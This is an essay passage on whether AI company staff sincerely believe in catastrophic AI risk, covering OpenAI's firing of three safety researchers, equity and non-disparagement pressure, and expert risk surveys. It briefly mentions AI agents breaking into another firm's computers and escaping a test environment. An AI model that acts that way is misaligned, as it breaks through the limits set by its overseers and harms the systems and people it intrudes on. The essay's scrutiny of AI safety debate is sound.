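On 2 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

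The researchers gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests.

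Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the three shared. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, made this point at the time. He did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step (凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026)). The three may have broken a reasonable rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly because they were inconvenient.

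The dismissals matter for judging sincerity even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers feared that what the company said about the case had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they were right, a safety researcher's silence will be weaker evidence of agreement in 2027 than it was before.

### Shares and secrecy after leaving

Former employees often keep shares in the company, so they can lose money by criticising it. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested (become his to keep). He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticised.

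Online critics of Robinson demanded that people who leave an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. They suspected that such people act on principle only after they become rich. Disclosure would help readers, but wealth is a poor reason to dismiss what someone says, because it explains when people speak better than it explains what they believe. A person with $20 million in the bank can be honest without worrying about his income, and if he still holds shares, his criticism may cost him money.

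Contracts can suppress criticism. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not take anyone's vested shares. While the terms were in force, a former employee's silence was almost no evidence of what they thought of the company.

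Ordinary confidentiality agreements still affect which criticisms the public hears. A former researcher can usually say he is frightened, but not describe the unreleased model or internal test that frightened him. Axios complained that the warnings of September 2026 were vague and impossible to check. A researcher who knows something alarming but cannot reveal it will sound much like one who has only a general fear.

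### What surveys can add

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who never post on X, but the best-known ones do not show what company staff in particular think about catastrophe. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The headline figures combine answers from academics and company researchers.

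In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The specialists were not a sample of AI companies' staff.

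The institute came closer in 2025 with a panel of more than 300 experts that included people from the AI industry as a separate group. It found no systematic differences between their forecasts and those of the computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. But the forecasts were mainly about how quickly AI would improve and spread, not whether it would cause a catastrophe, and people who work in the industry are a much wider group than the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic.

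None of these surveys can therefore test Marks's claim that senior employees are the most worried. A better survey would ask staff at the leading companies and academics with similar expertise to estimate the danger and, separately, how their own company (or, for academics, a named company) affects it. If rewards shape belief, the gap between staff and academics should be wider on the second question.

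Employees might not answer honestly if they feared a manager could identify them. Researchers could get round this by giving half the staff a list of four harmless statements and asking only how many they agree with. The other half would get the same list plus "My company is making a catastrophe more likely". If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30 per cent of the second group must agree with the extra statement, though nobody could tell which individuals did.

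Rewarding accuracy, as the economists did with the debaters, is harder for forecasts of human extinction because nobody could collect a prize afterward. Researchers could instead pay for accurate forecasts of smaller events, such as whether another agent will escape from a company's test environment within six months. These forecasts would test the belief that "we can manage it" more directly than an estimate of extinction risk would.

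### Comparison with the earlier industries

Two of the three conditions drawn from the earlier industries currently suggest that AI insiders are sincere. Informed outsiders disagree widely about the danger, with Hinton's estimate at 10 to 20 per cent and the superforecasters' at 0.38 per cent, so an insider can honestly hold almost any opinion in that range. Insiders can also honestly believe that their company will keep its systems under control, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence to test that belief.

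The people who study the danger are also freer to speak than the tobacco companies' chemists were. Hubinger said publicly, under his own name, that Anthropic had not solved the problem. But Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI's dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, may also discourage others from speaking out.

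Fear of punishment is the condition most likely to change. For years AI companies could talk about extinction with little risk to themselves, and the talk may even have helped them recruit worried researchers. But a listed company's shareholders can sue when bad news lowers the share price, and a company whose agents have broken into another firm's computers must consider its liability. Lawyers at such companies will have more reason to control what staff say and to discourage studies with awkward results. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. If OpenAI or a rival withdrew such access, the closest precedent would be DuPont's refusal to pay for a study of its chemical until somebody sued.

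AI companies resemble Exxon's scientists in how they assess the danger. Those scientists published their forecasts and broadly agreed with independent experts. Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies do not generally deny the danger in public. They look more like the bank whose analysts, in 2005, correctly described a meltdown but gave it a probability of 5 per cent when they assess whether they can manage the danger. AI developers, whose profits depend on the belief that they will keep control of their systems, have described in detail how they could lose it.
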